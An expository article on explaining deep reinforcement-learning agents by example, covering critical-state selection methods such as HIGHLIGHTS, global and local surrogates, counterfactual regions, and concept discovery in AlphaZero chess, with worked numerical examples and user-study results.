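# Explaining deep reinforcement-learning decisions by example, with selected data and global surrogates

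## What it means to explain a trained agent by example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores what it has learned in a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that it uses to choose an action from a description of the situation. Such agents play Go and StarCraft II at a very high level, and researchers have trained others to control robots and manage communication networks.

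Nobody can tell why a trained agent chose an action by reading its weights. This is a minor problem in a game but a serious one in a hospital or a car, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning has developed to address it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

To explain a trained agent by example, researchers select a few concrete cases from the many that the agent meets or learns from, and show them to a person in place of rules or scores. In a related approach, researchers use the selected cases to build a simple model that imitates the agent and that a person can read. Both approaches depend heavily on the selection, because badly chosen cases can leave someone confident in a wrong picture of the agent.

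### A robot, a goal and a staircase

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) builds its argument on an example in which a robot has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The upper route looks shorter, so a person watching expects the robot to take it, but that route passes close to a staircase, and the robot takes the lower one. A few invented numbers make it easier to follow what the robot has learned.

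Each square of the floor is a state, and each move is an action. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, each square beside the stairs gives a reward of -2, and all other squares give 0. The designer also sets a discount factor, say 0.9, which makes later rewards worth less, so a reward one move further away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two moves further away counts for 0.81. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot cannot turn back, so its first move determines the route.

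The lower route takes six moves and avoids the stairs, so from the start it is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. The upper route takes four moves, which makes the goal worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, but the second and third moves land beside the stairs, and the penalties of 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.42 reduce the total to 3.87. These totals are action values, written Q(s,a). An action value is the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. This robot's policy is to take the action with the highest Q, so it moves down.

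The robot starts without these numbers. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, every value begins at some arbitrary figure, such as zero, and each step the robot takes changes one value a little:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the state the agent has reached. The "max" term is the value of the best action available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the new evidence. With α at 0.5, the first arrival at the goal raises the value of the final move from 0 to 5, the second to 7.5 and the third to 8.75. On later runs, a discounted share of this value spreads to the move before the final one, then to the one before that, and so on back to the start. The penalties by the stairs spread back in the same way. One stored step of this experience (state, action,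 reward and what followed) is a training record, and a run of consecutive steps is a trajectory.

A table with one entry per state and action is enough for a small floor, but it is impractical when the state is a camera image, because the agent rarely sees the same image twice. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a value for each action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) discusses this design alongside proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. With either algorithm, each training record slightly changes weights that many states share, so no single weight is specific to the staircase or the goal.

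### What training discards

The robot did not go up because the network's value for that move was 3.87, and its value for another move was 5.90. This explanation is correct but nearly useless, because a ten-move route with no stairs nearby would also score 3.87 (10 × 0.9⁹). Someone who knew that the stairs were the reason for the low score could put a gate across them, which would not help if the reason were a ten-move detour.

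Alabdulkarim and colleagues trace the loss of information to Q itself. The action value reduces all future rewards to one real number because the policy needs only one number per action, and the experiences behind that number can't be recovered once training ends. An explanation therefore has to use information that the action values no longer contain.

### Three kinds of data point

Some of that material comes from the states that the trained agent visits. Researchers record the robot as it runs and pick out a few moments to show. The spot in front of the wall is an obvious pick because the robot's choice there affects the outcome far more than a move halfway down a corridor. Formal measures of state importance try to capture that difference. Such clips show what the robot does, but viewers have to guess why. Someone who watches it turn down may think the stairs, the wall or the colour of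 the floor caused the turn.

Training records come closer to showing what caused a decision. The robot learned about the stairs from the records of its steps beside them, each of which carried a penalty of 2. Without those penalties, the upper route would have scored 7.29 and the robot would have chosen it. Finding such records requires the saved training data and a method of data attribution, which estimates how much each record contributed to a behaviour. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues call explanation by critical states "state-level" and explanation by training records "dataset-level". They write that critical states help with debugging, while influential records also help engineers find harmful experiences and decide what data to collect next.

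Another option is to fit a small model at every state, each accurate near that state. For the robot, one such model might amount to "in this corner of the floor, the closer a move brings the robot to the stairs, the lower its value". Researchers can then keep a few of the models, much as they might keep a few of the states. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) describes its method as a search for representative explanations, where earlier work searched for representative data items.

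### Local explanations and global surrogates

A local explanation accounts for one decision, or for behaviour near one state. A global surrogate is a simple, readable model that researchers fit to imitate the agent everywhere. Decision trees are the usual choice. Saulières lists 34 works that build a surrogate of the policy, and 17 of them use a tree.

The best-known recipe for local explanation is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, devised for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The procedure takes the case in question, makes many altered copies of it, and runs the complex model on every copy. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. LIME then fits a simple model to the weighted results, typically a sum over a few features. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

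L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, πₓ holds the closeness weights, L measures how badly g imitates f near the case x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The two terms pull against each other. A simpler model is easier to read and, as a rule, imitates less well, and every surrogate, local or global, strikes some bargain of this sort.

Explaining a single prediction can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class, so the high accuracy depended partly on an accidental correlation in the data.

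Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the agent does, and a fidelity score means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. For a tree that imitates a policy, the natural measure is the share of states in which the tree and the agent pick the same action. A list of supposedly critical states contains no predicted actions to compare with the agent's, so researchers commonly disturb the agent in those states and measure how far its reward falls, as Cheng and colleagues describe. A tree could agree with the agent in most states but disagree in the few that decide the outcome, and it would still score well on the share of matching actions.

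The trade-off between a surrogate's simplicity and its fidelity depends on the size of the region it covers. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, give a toy example in which a decision tree with seven leaves agrees with the complex model on 92% of points across the whole space. Within a smaller region, a tree of that size can do at least as well, or a smaller tree can match the 92%. This is because a straight line can follow a short stretch of a winding decision boundary even when it can't follow the whole boundary.

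A simple model that is accurate only in a small neighbourhood is no guide to what happens outside it. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME's simple model may even degenerate when the neighbourhood becomes too small. The weighting formula, which gives a copy at distance D from the original a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), suggests why. As the width σ tends to zero, almost no copy except the original keeps any weight, so there is nothing left to fit a slope to.

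Researchers who hold a whole set of local models therefore also ask about coverage, the share of states for which at least one model in the set is accurate enough. In the definition that Seppäläinen and colleagues use, one fixes an error tolerance ε, takes for each data point the smallest error that any model in the set makes there, and counts the points where that error is no more than ε:

C(S, ε) = (number of points j with minᵢ∈S ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), ŷⱼ) ≤ ε) / n

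Here ℓ is the error, gᵢ(xⱼ) the output of local model i at point j, ŷⱼ the output of the complex model there, and n the number of points.

Good local explanations may not combine into a good global one. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that a feature can matter near one case but not overall, or the reverse. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted simple models around the same point, drawing samples from smaller and smaller circles. The first feature's weight was positive in the widest circle but negative in narrower ones, so anyone who applied the explanation from one scale to the other would get the direction of the effect wrong.

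High coverage only guarantees that some model in the set fits each state, so the reader still has to know which one. For example, "down beats up" is right where the robot starts but wrong on the far side of the wall, where a robot on the lower route has to go back up to reach the goal.

### Roots in case-based reasoning

Explaining by example is older than deep learning. A case-based reasoning system solves a new problem by retrieving a similar solved one, reusing its solution, revising whatever does not fit, and storing the result for next time. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, note that the retrieved cases also explain the answer. Researchers later paired such systems with neural networks, as "twins". When the network predicts the price of a house, for example, its twin uses the network's feature weights to retrieve similar houses with known prices.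 Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, date the first combinations of the two techniques to 1989 and the first true twins to 1999, and their search through 1,102 results found only 21 distinct twin systems. Prototype selection, a related approach, picks stored examples that each stand for a group of similar cases, but most methods do so without consulting the model, so they describe the data more than the model's behaviour. Explaining by example is appealing because human experts also reason from precedent, but Keane and Kenny observe that researchers have not always tested with users whether this makes the systems transparent. Poché and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does, which is that a person who sees two red, round objects may conclude that colour matters when the model responds to shape.

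### What users and engineers need

A developer can inspect, retrain or repair the agent, but a user who lives or works with it cannot change it. In *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, the affected user asks why an outcome occurred or what could change it, while the developer looks into data quality or the structure of the model.

The user mostly wants to predict what the agent will do, such as whether the robot will take the long way round tomorrow and whether it would still do so with a gate across the stairs. These questions can arise even when nothing has gone wrong, as with the robot in the example, which was behaving optimally. The user also has to decide when to rely on the agent. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A single example may be enough to decide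 the first, but deciding the second requires a selection of examples that fairly represents the agent's behaviour, including the situations it handles badly.

The engineer has to find the cause of a fault and change it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes to judge explanations by how much they help with this, using a planned benchmark of deliberately broken agents. One of these agents collects treasure on a six-by-six grid, where small treasures are worth 1 and large ones 10. Its fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. If a small treasure is two moves away and a large one is six moves away, their discounted values are 0.99 and 9.51 with the correct factor, but 0.30 and 0.02 with the faulty one, so the agent goes for the small treasure.

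The explanation "it goes for whatever is close" would let a user predict this agent well, but it would not tell the engineer which fault to repair. Another fault in the same benchmark, a cut in the large reward from 10 to 1.5, also keeps the agent near the small treasures but needs a different repair. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the opposite mismatch, in which an explanation built for debugging may help a researcher without telling end users how far to trust the agent.

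They also argue for testing what people can do with an explanation, such as predicting the agent's next action or identifying its goal, before asking how much they like it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man from four kinds of explanation. Participants did better than chance with only one kind, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

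## Choosing which of an agent's states to show

A trained agent passes through many states in a single run, and most of them would teach a viewer little. A self-driving car, for example, may spend an hour in a traffic jam. Someone judging the car by watching it must either sit through the hour or skip it and risk missing an important moment. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that select the few states worth showing.

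In the example of the robot and the staircase, that state is the spot in front of the wall, where the values of the two routes differ by 2.03. The best-known selection rule computes this kind of difference for every state.

### The gap between the best and the worst action

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, set out to summarise an agent much as a scouting agency cuts a player's matches down to the telling moments. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, scores each state by its importance:

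I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The maximum and minimum are taken over the actions available in s. If three actions have values of 10, 9 and 8, the gap is 2, and if they have values of 5, 4 and −20, it is 25. The agent is better off in the first state whatever it does, but its choice matters far more in the second. Saulières traces this notion of importance to work by Clouse in 1996. VIPER, a method for turning a policy into a decision tree, weights states in a similar way.

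HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps a list of the five most important states so far. A new state is added if the list has a free place. If the list is full, the new state replaces the entry with the smallest gap, provided its own gap is larger. A single frame is hard to interpret without context, so each entry includes a clip of 40 consecutive states that ends ten steps after the important one. To stop clips from overlapping, the algorithm waits 50 steps after each addition before it considers another state, so it misses a more important state that appears 20 steps later.

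The five most important states may also be nearly identical. Suppose the list holds four narrow escapes from a ghost, with gaps of 30, 28, 27 and 26, and one chance to eat a valuable pellet, with a gap of 12. The agent then reaches a fifth escape, with a gap of 25. Plain HIGHLIGHTS replaces the pellet state with this escape. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state only with the listed state most similar to it. Here that is one of the other escapes, which all have larger gaps, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves out the fifth escape and keeps the pellet state. This variant needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features.

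### Can viewers pick the better player?

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 online participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Every participant compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play, which are what a viewer with limited time would see by watching from the beginning.

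The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. The opening clips misled people most in that last comparison, which should have been the easiest. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people judged it worse for that.

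In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaced the opening clips, and 48 new participants made the same choices. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often explained their choices by saying they had seen one agent get caught or the other eat a ghost. The two methods did about equally well on the other two pairs. Both beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

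In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary cannot tell what it leaves out, so they feel well informed either way.

Choosing the better of two agents is also a modest test, because a person can do it without being able to predict what either agent will do next. Later studies used harder tasks and got mixed results. For example, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that HIGHLIGHTS helped people identify agents' priorities in Pac-Man but not in highway driving.

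### One absurd action, and agents without action values

In the state with values of 5, 4 and −20, almost all of the gap comes from an action the agent would never take. A driver can always steer into the crash barrier, so an empty stretch of motorway could score as high as a near-collision. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this problem gets worse as the number of actions grows.

One remedy is to subtract the second-highest value instead of the lowest. Septon and colleagues did this for Pac-Man, following earlier work by Huber and colleagues. Their version of the game offers nine actions, four of them diagonal moves that the game converts into ordinary ones. The agents often ignore these redundant actions, whose values are always low, so the original formula would partly measure how little the agent thinks of a useless button. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate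 Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average value instead. A few invented states show how much the choice matters:

| Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus second | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 4, −20 | 25 | 1 | 8.67 |
| 10, 10, −20, −20 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| nineteen actions at 5, one at −20 | 25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The third row could be a corridor junction with two ways past a ghost and two ways into it. Half the moves are disastrous, yet the formula that uses the second-best action gives the state a score of zero. The formula that uses the average works better there, and in the last row it also gives less weight to the single absurd action. It looks like the safest default of the three, although one absurd action still inflates the score when a state has only three actions.

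Agents trained with proximal policy optimization or similar algorithms may have no action values at all. Huang and colleagues offer two ways round this. If training also produced an estimate of how good each state is, an engineer can try every action for one step in a simulator and see how good the resulting states are. Otherwise, the engineer can use the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

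H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the policy's entropy there is below a chosen threshold, reasoning that the agent strongly prefers one action in such a state. With three actions, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while an even split gives 1.10.

The entropy rule works only if the agent is undecided where the choice of action doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is almost certain everywhere, and then every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training their agents with an algorithm that adds a bonus for acting randomly, so that the agents acted decisively only where their choice affected the reward. Even then, they found action values more reliable. The entropy rule is therefore doubtful for an agent already trained in the usual way.

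All of these scores depend on the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir consider this a weakness, since a badly trained agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. Huang and colleagues use it to show people when the agent may need help. If a car's critical states include pedestrians on crosswalks but none crossing elsewhere, a passenger learns to be ready to take the wheel when someone crosses outside a crosswalk. This inference is sound only if the passenger sees a fairly complete list of critical states. In a summary of five clips, a state may be missing only because it ranked sixth.

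### Ordinary moments, rare ones and bad ones

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose several reasons to show a state besides a large gap. They pick states that the agent visits very often or very rarely, and states where it nearly always takes the same action or where its choice varies a lot (again measured by entropy). They also pick local maxima, which are at least as good as every state that can follow them, and local minima, which are at least as bad. Finally, they extract the most likely path from a local minimum to a local maximum, to show how the agent recovers from a bad state.

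To find out what each of these conveys, they trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river on logs. One agent was well tuned. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious on the road. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the others' 200, and never reached the far bank. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, who did not know that the players were programs. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary and judged how far each player could get and how much help it needed.

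The table shows how far people's judgments of the three players, relative to one another, differed from the players' real records. A score of 0 means the judgments matched the records, and 1 means they differed as much as possible.

| Clips shown | Level the player can reach | Help the player needs |
|---|---|---|
| Local maxima only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Local minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Frequent states only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
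| Rare states only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When people saw frequent states, they accurately judged how far the players would get but badly misjudged how much help the players needed. Rare states had the opposite effect, and people judged both well when they saw a mixture of the two. Showing one clip of every type led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence, so more variety did not help further. People judged nearly as well from a single sequence as from the best mixture, and they were most confident with the single sequence.

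None of the eleven summaries showed what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, but its difficulty was jumping onto the logs. It usually died under a car after reaching the grass beside the river, because it rated any other move above a jump towards the water. The fault was a single number in its reward, but an engineer who saw only the clips might well have given it more practice with traffic.

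### Ranking whole runs

Another option is to choose complete trajectories. In December 2025, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extended the gap to score them. They multiply each state's gap by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the result over the run:

I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ [max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)] × |V(s) / V(s_final)|

Here |τ| is the length of the trajectory, V(s) is the agent's estimate of how good state s is, and s_final is the goal state.

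They tested the score on both good and bad runs collected throughout training. When the task was to land a simulated spacecraft, the five runs with the largest average gap all reached the 1,000-step time limit and earned an average reward of 117. With the goal term included, the top five averaged a reward of 207 and took 319 steps. A craft that hovers until time runs out could presumably crash after a single bad thrust at any moment, which would keep its average gap high although it never lands. On a second task, swinging up a jointed arm, the goal term made little difference (68.8 steps against 70.0).

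Clifford F and colleagues took the best run and replayed it many times, each time forcing a different action at one state and letting the agent carry on from there. Every alternative landing earned less than the original. When they repeated this with the run that the plain gap had selected, some of the alternatives earned more. The comparison gives a user a concrete answer to "why this path?", but it is biased towards the chosen run, because the procedure keeps the run with the best outcome among those at the top of the ranking. It therefore shows the agent at its best, and Sequeira and Gervasio found that good moments alone can leave people with wrong expectations.

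The method is least useful for a fully trained, optimal agent. Clifford F and colleagues report that such an agent's runs are nearly identical in quality, so ranking them explains little. They suggest looking for the few critical states within one run instead. Those states must still be chosen, and the size of the gap is only one possible basis for choosing them.

### Where the agent is heading

An agent isn't necessarily trying to reach the states where a mistake would do a lot of harm. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) trained one agent to eat food in a small version of Pac-Man and penalised it for eating the power pill. The best-minus-worst gap picked out moments when Pac-Man was right beside something it should or shouldn't eat. Those moments matter, but they don't show where the agent was heading.

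Luss and colleagues look for "strategic states", which serve as intermediate goals. They first draw a network of the policy's moves between states, in which each link has a length of −log f, where f is the probability that the agent makes that move in one step. The shortest path through the network is then also the most likely one. For example, two moves with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of 0.81 and a combined length of 0.21. They make a shorter path than a single move with a probability of 0.5, which has a length of 0.69.

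The method next divides the states into groups. For a state s in a group Φ, let C(s,Φ) be the number of likeliest paths that start in the group, end outside it and pass through s. A doorway has a high count, and a corner of the room a low one. The grouping minimises

Σ_Φ Σ_{s∈Φ} [ (s − c_Φ)² − η C(s,Φ) ]

The squared term keeps groups compact. In it, s is the state's position on an abstract map, which the researchers compute so that states with likely paths between them lie close together, and c_Φ is the centre of the group. The other term draws a state into the group whose exits run through it, and η sets how strongly. The algorithm starts from random groups, moves each state to the group that suits it best, recomputes the centres, and repeats until the total stops improving.

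Within each group, the method then chooses strategic states g₁ to g_m that maximise

Σ C(gᵢ,Φ) − λ Σ max( γ(gᵢ,gⱼ), γ(gⱼ,gᵢ) )

where the second sum covers every pair of chosen states and γ is the likelihood of the likeliest path from one to the other. The formula favours states on many exit paths and penalises pairs that lie close together. Suppose three candidates have counts of 40, 38 and 20, and λ is 50. The algorithm takes the 40 first. If the 38 is right next to it, with a path likelihood of 0.9, adding it would change the total by 38 − 45 = −7. If the likelihood for the 20 is only 0.1, adding that one contributes 20 − 5 = 15, so the 20 is the better choice.

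Greedy selection picks the best next state each time and never revisits earlier choices. Luss and colleagues justify it by proving that the objective is submodular, meaning that a state adds less to a longer list than to a shorter one. This holds because a state's count does not depend on the rest of the list, while its penalty grows with every state already chosen. Greedy selection tends to do well on such problems. However, the textbook guarantee of at least 63% of the best possible score also requires that adding a state never lowers the total, and adding a state can lower the total in this formula.

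The clearest result comes from four rooms, an 11-by-11 grid with a goal in one corner. When set to find four groups of states, the method recovered the rooms almost perfectly, using only the policy's movements as information about the walls. It chose the doors as strategic states, and in the two rooms next to the goal room, it gave the top rank to the door that led straight to the goal. Grouping states by the agent's action instead produced scattered patches that are hard to describe.

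In larger games the full network can't be computed, so the method covers only the states within a few moves of the current one. In door-key, an agent has to get through a door into the next room. When the door was locked, the strategic states showed the agent finding and picking up a key, and when it was unlocked, they showed it finding the door and passing through. In the small Pac-Man, the agent rewarded for food headed for uneaten squares, while the one rewarded for catching the ghost kept away from the power pill as long as the ghost was near it. Pong was harder because the program had no access to the opponent's policy, so the researchers had to estimate the paths by simulation. The strategic states in Pong showed the paddle waiting near the bottom of the screen or staying above the ball. Luss and colleagues interpreted these as sensible tactics, but a viewer would have to supply a similar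 interpretation.

A selection like this is of little use if it changes with every irrelevant detail. In Pac-Man, removing three random pieces of food shifted Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by 0.63 of a square on average.

In a user study, Luss and colleagues showed people explanations of the two Pac-Man agents and asked whether each described the eater, the hunter, or was unclear. The explanations used either strategic states or VIPER, whose rules the researchers drew on pictures of the board to make them easier to read. Each participant answered ten questions per method. The researchers collected 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds and removed five as likely duplicates. Participants identified the agent significantly more often with strategic states than with VIPER (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared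 with more than 25% of those from VIPER.

The study gives good evidence that strategic states convey an agent's goal better than action-based rules do, at least when people know the two possible goals in advance. It doesn't show whether strategic states also do better than HIGHLIGHTS, which Luss and colleagues left out because it requires Q-value estimates and because the states it selects as important are not meant as places to aim for.

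### How much could change before the agent acted differently

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, December 2025) explains a single action, such as a taxi agent driving into a wall, using the states around it. A selection of the agent's best moments would not help someone who wants to understand that action. The paper describes each state as a list of factors, which in its taxi game are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the number of squares between the taxi positions, plus one for each of the other factors that differs. Moving the taxi two squares and changing the destination therefore gives a distance of 3.

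The explanation consists of a robustness region and a set of minimal counterfactuals. The robustness region contains every state that can be reached from the present one by changing a single factor by one unit at a time, without the agent's action ever changing. The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states in which the agent acts differently. One search finds both. It starts at the present state and works outwards, checking the agent's action at each new state and going no further from any state where the action differs. By definition, every state closer than the minimal counterfactuals has the same action as the present one, so a shortest path to any of them stays inside the region until its last step, and the search can't miss them.

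The search queries the agent itself instead of a simplified model that might be wrong, so its fidelity is perfect for every state it visits. It needs no action values, but it requires an agent that always takes the same action in the same state.

Elashkin and Grumberg compared a taxi agent before, halfway through and after training. In one state, the taxi stands next to its passenger and should pick them up. The untrained agent drove north into a wall, and would have done the same across a region of nine states with no evident pattern. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked up the passenger, and would have done so across a region of three states that differed only in the destination, which has no bearing on a pickup. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should.

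In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach a passenger. The half-trained agent went north, and any change to the state made it do something different. The trained agent went south throughout a region of 125 states, a quarter of all those in the game. The size of a region therefore doesn't measure quality on its own. A good agent should pick someone up only in specific states but keep driving the same way across many, so a reader has to know whether to expect a small or a large region to interpret its size.

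An engineer can use the regions to find weak spots. In a second game, where an agent crosses an empty room to a goal, the agent moved forward in two similar-looking states, but one had a region of 16 states and the other a region of only two. In the state with the smaller region, a shift of a single square could make the agent turn instead. An engineer could not have learned this from the agent's total reward.

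The search takes longer as regions grow, and for large games Elashkin and Grumberg stop it once they have found the nearest counterfactuals. The results also depend on the factors that the user chooses. If the factors are raw pixels, the nearest counterfactual might be a few changed pixels that mean nothing to a person. Some of the altered states could never occur in play, yet they may make a decision look fragile.

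For the robot at the wall, the value gap identifies where a wrong turn would reduce the robot's expected reward the most, which helps a user decide when to pay attention. A strategic state would more likely be the corner where the lower route rounds the wall, and would show the user where the robot is going. STACHE would show how far the starting point could shift before the robot took the upper route instead. It could also show whether a gate across the stairs would change the robot's decision, but only if the robot's description of the floor can represent a gate.

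## Teaching chess grandmasters with positions chosen from AlphaZero

Most viewers can tell a good move from a bad one in a simple game like Pac-Man. But when an agent plays better than any human, a viewer may mistake the best move for a bad one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such moves to four of the strongest chess players in the world, using only selected examples.

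AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead along many lines of play before choosing a move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between the network's internal activity and human chess concepts, although none of those concepts were present in the network when training began. Schut and colleagues looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

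### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, which produce 16,384 activations each. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, which they write as a vector v with one weight per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. Other researchers have recovered many known concepts from networks in this way, but the method misses any concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

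Nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody knows, so the method takes its labels from AlphaZero's search. From any starting position, the search rates one line of play best and others lower. If a concept is the reason for the choice, positions along the best line should score higher on v than positions at the same depth in the worse lines. The researchers therefore solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

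Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations t moves into the best line, and z⁻(t, j) for those at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the line, and T̃ is the last branching point, usually five moves before the end. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimising it pushes most of the weights to zero.

In practice, the formula needs a small margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint with a total of zero. Suppose there are only three activations, and the better line must score at least 1 more than the worse one. After one move, the better line has activations (2, 5, 1) and the worse one (2, 3, 1). After two moves, they have (3, 6, 1) and (4, 4, 1). With the vector (0, 0.5, 0), the better line scores exactly 1 more both times. No vector with a smaller total absolute weight works, because the first pair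 differs only in the second activation, by 2, so that activation's weight must be at least 0.5.

For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also discard pairs of lines that the search rates almost equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

### Discarding what is familiar or can't be learned

Because the vectors have thousands of weights and comparatively few constraints, many will fit a position by accident, and others will describe ideas that every club player knows. To make familiar ideas less likely, Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo rating points apart, preferred different moves. At that gap, the stronger version should take about 61% of the points in a match, so the two differ only in what AlphaZero learned late in training.

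The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, the students learned more from the concept's positions than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

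Training on the concept's positions also made the student better at random positions, and did so more than training on random positions. The concept's positions were good chess lessons in general, so it is harder to say that a pupil who improves has learned the particular concept.

A last filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and extracted from each set a list of basic directions, which can be combined to approximate other vectors. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions on each list:

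novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 pass the first filter and 17 or 18 pass both. Because "novel" here means absent from a sample of games, an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could be counted as novel.

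### From a direction to a set of puzzles

To find examples of a surviving concept, the researchers run AlphaZero's search on a new position and compare its best line with a worse one. The position is a prototype if the best line scores at least as high on v as the worse line at every step. Each prototype becomes a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the answer. If the method works, the right move is right for the same reason in all of a concept's prototypes, whereas selecting positions by the gap in action values finds moments when a wrong move does a lot of harm.

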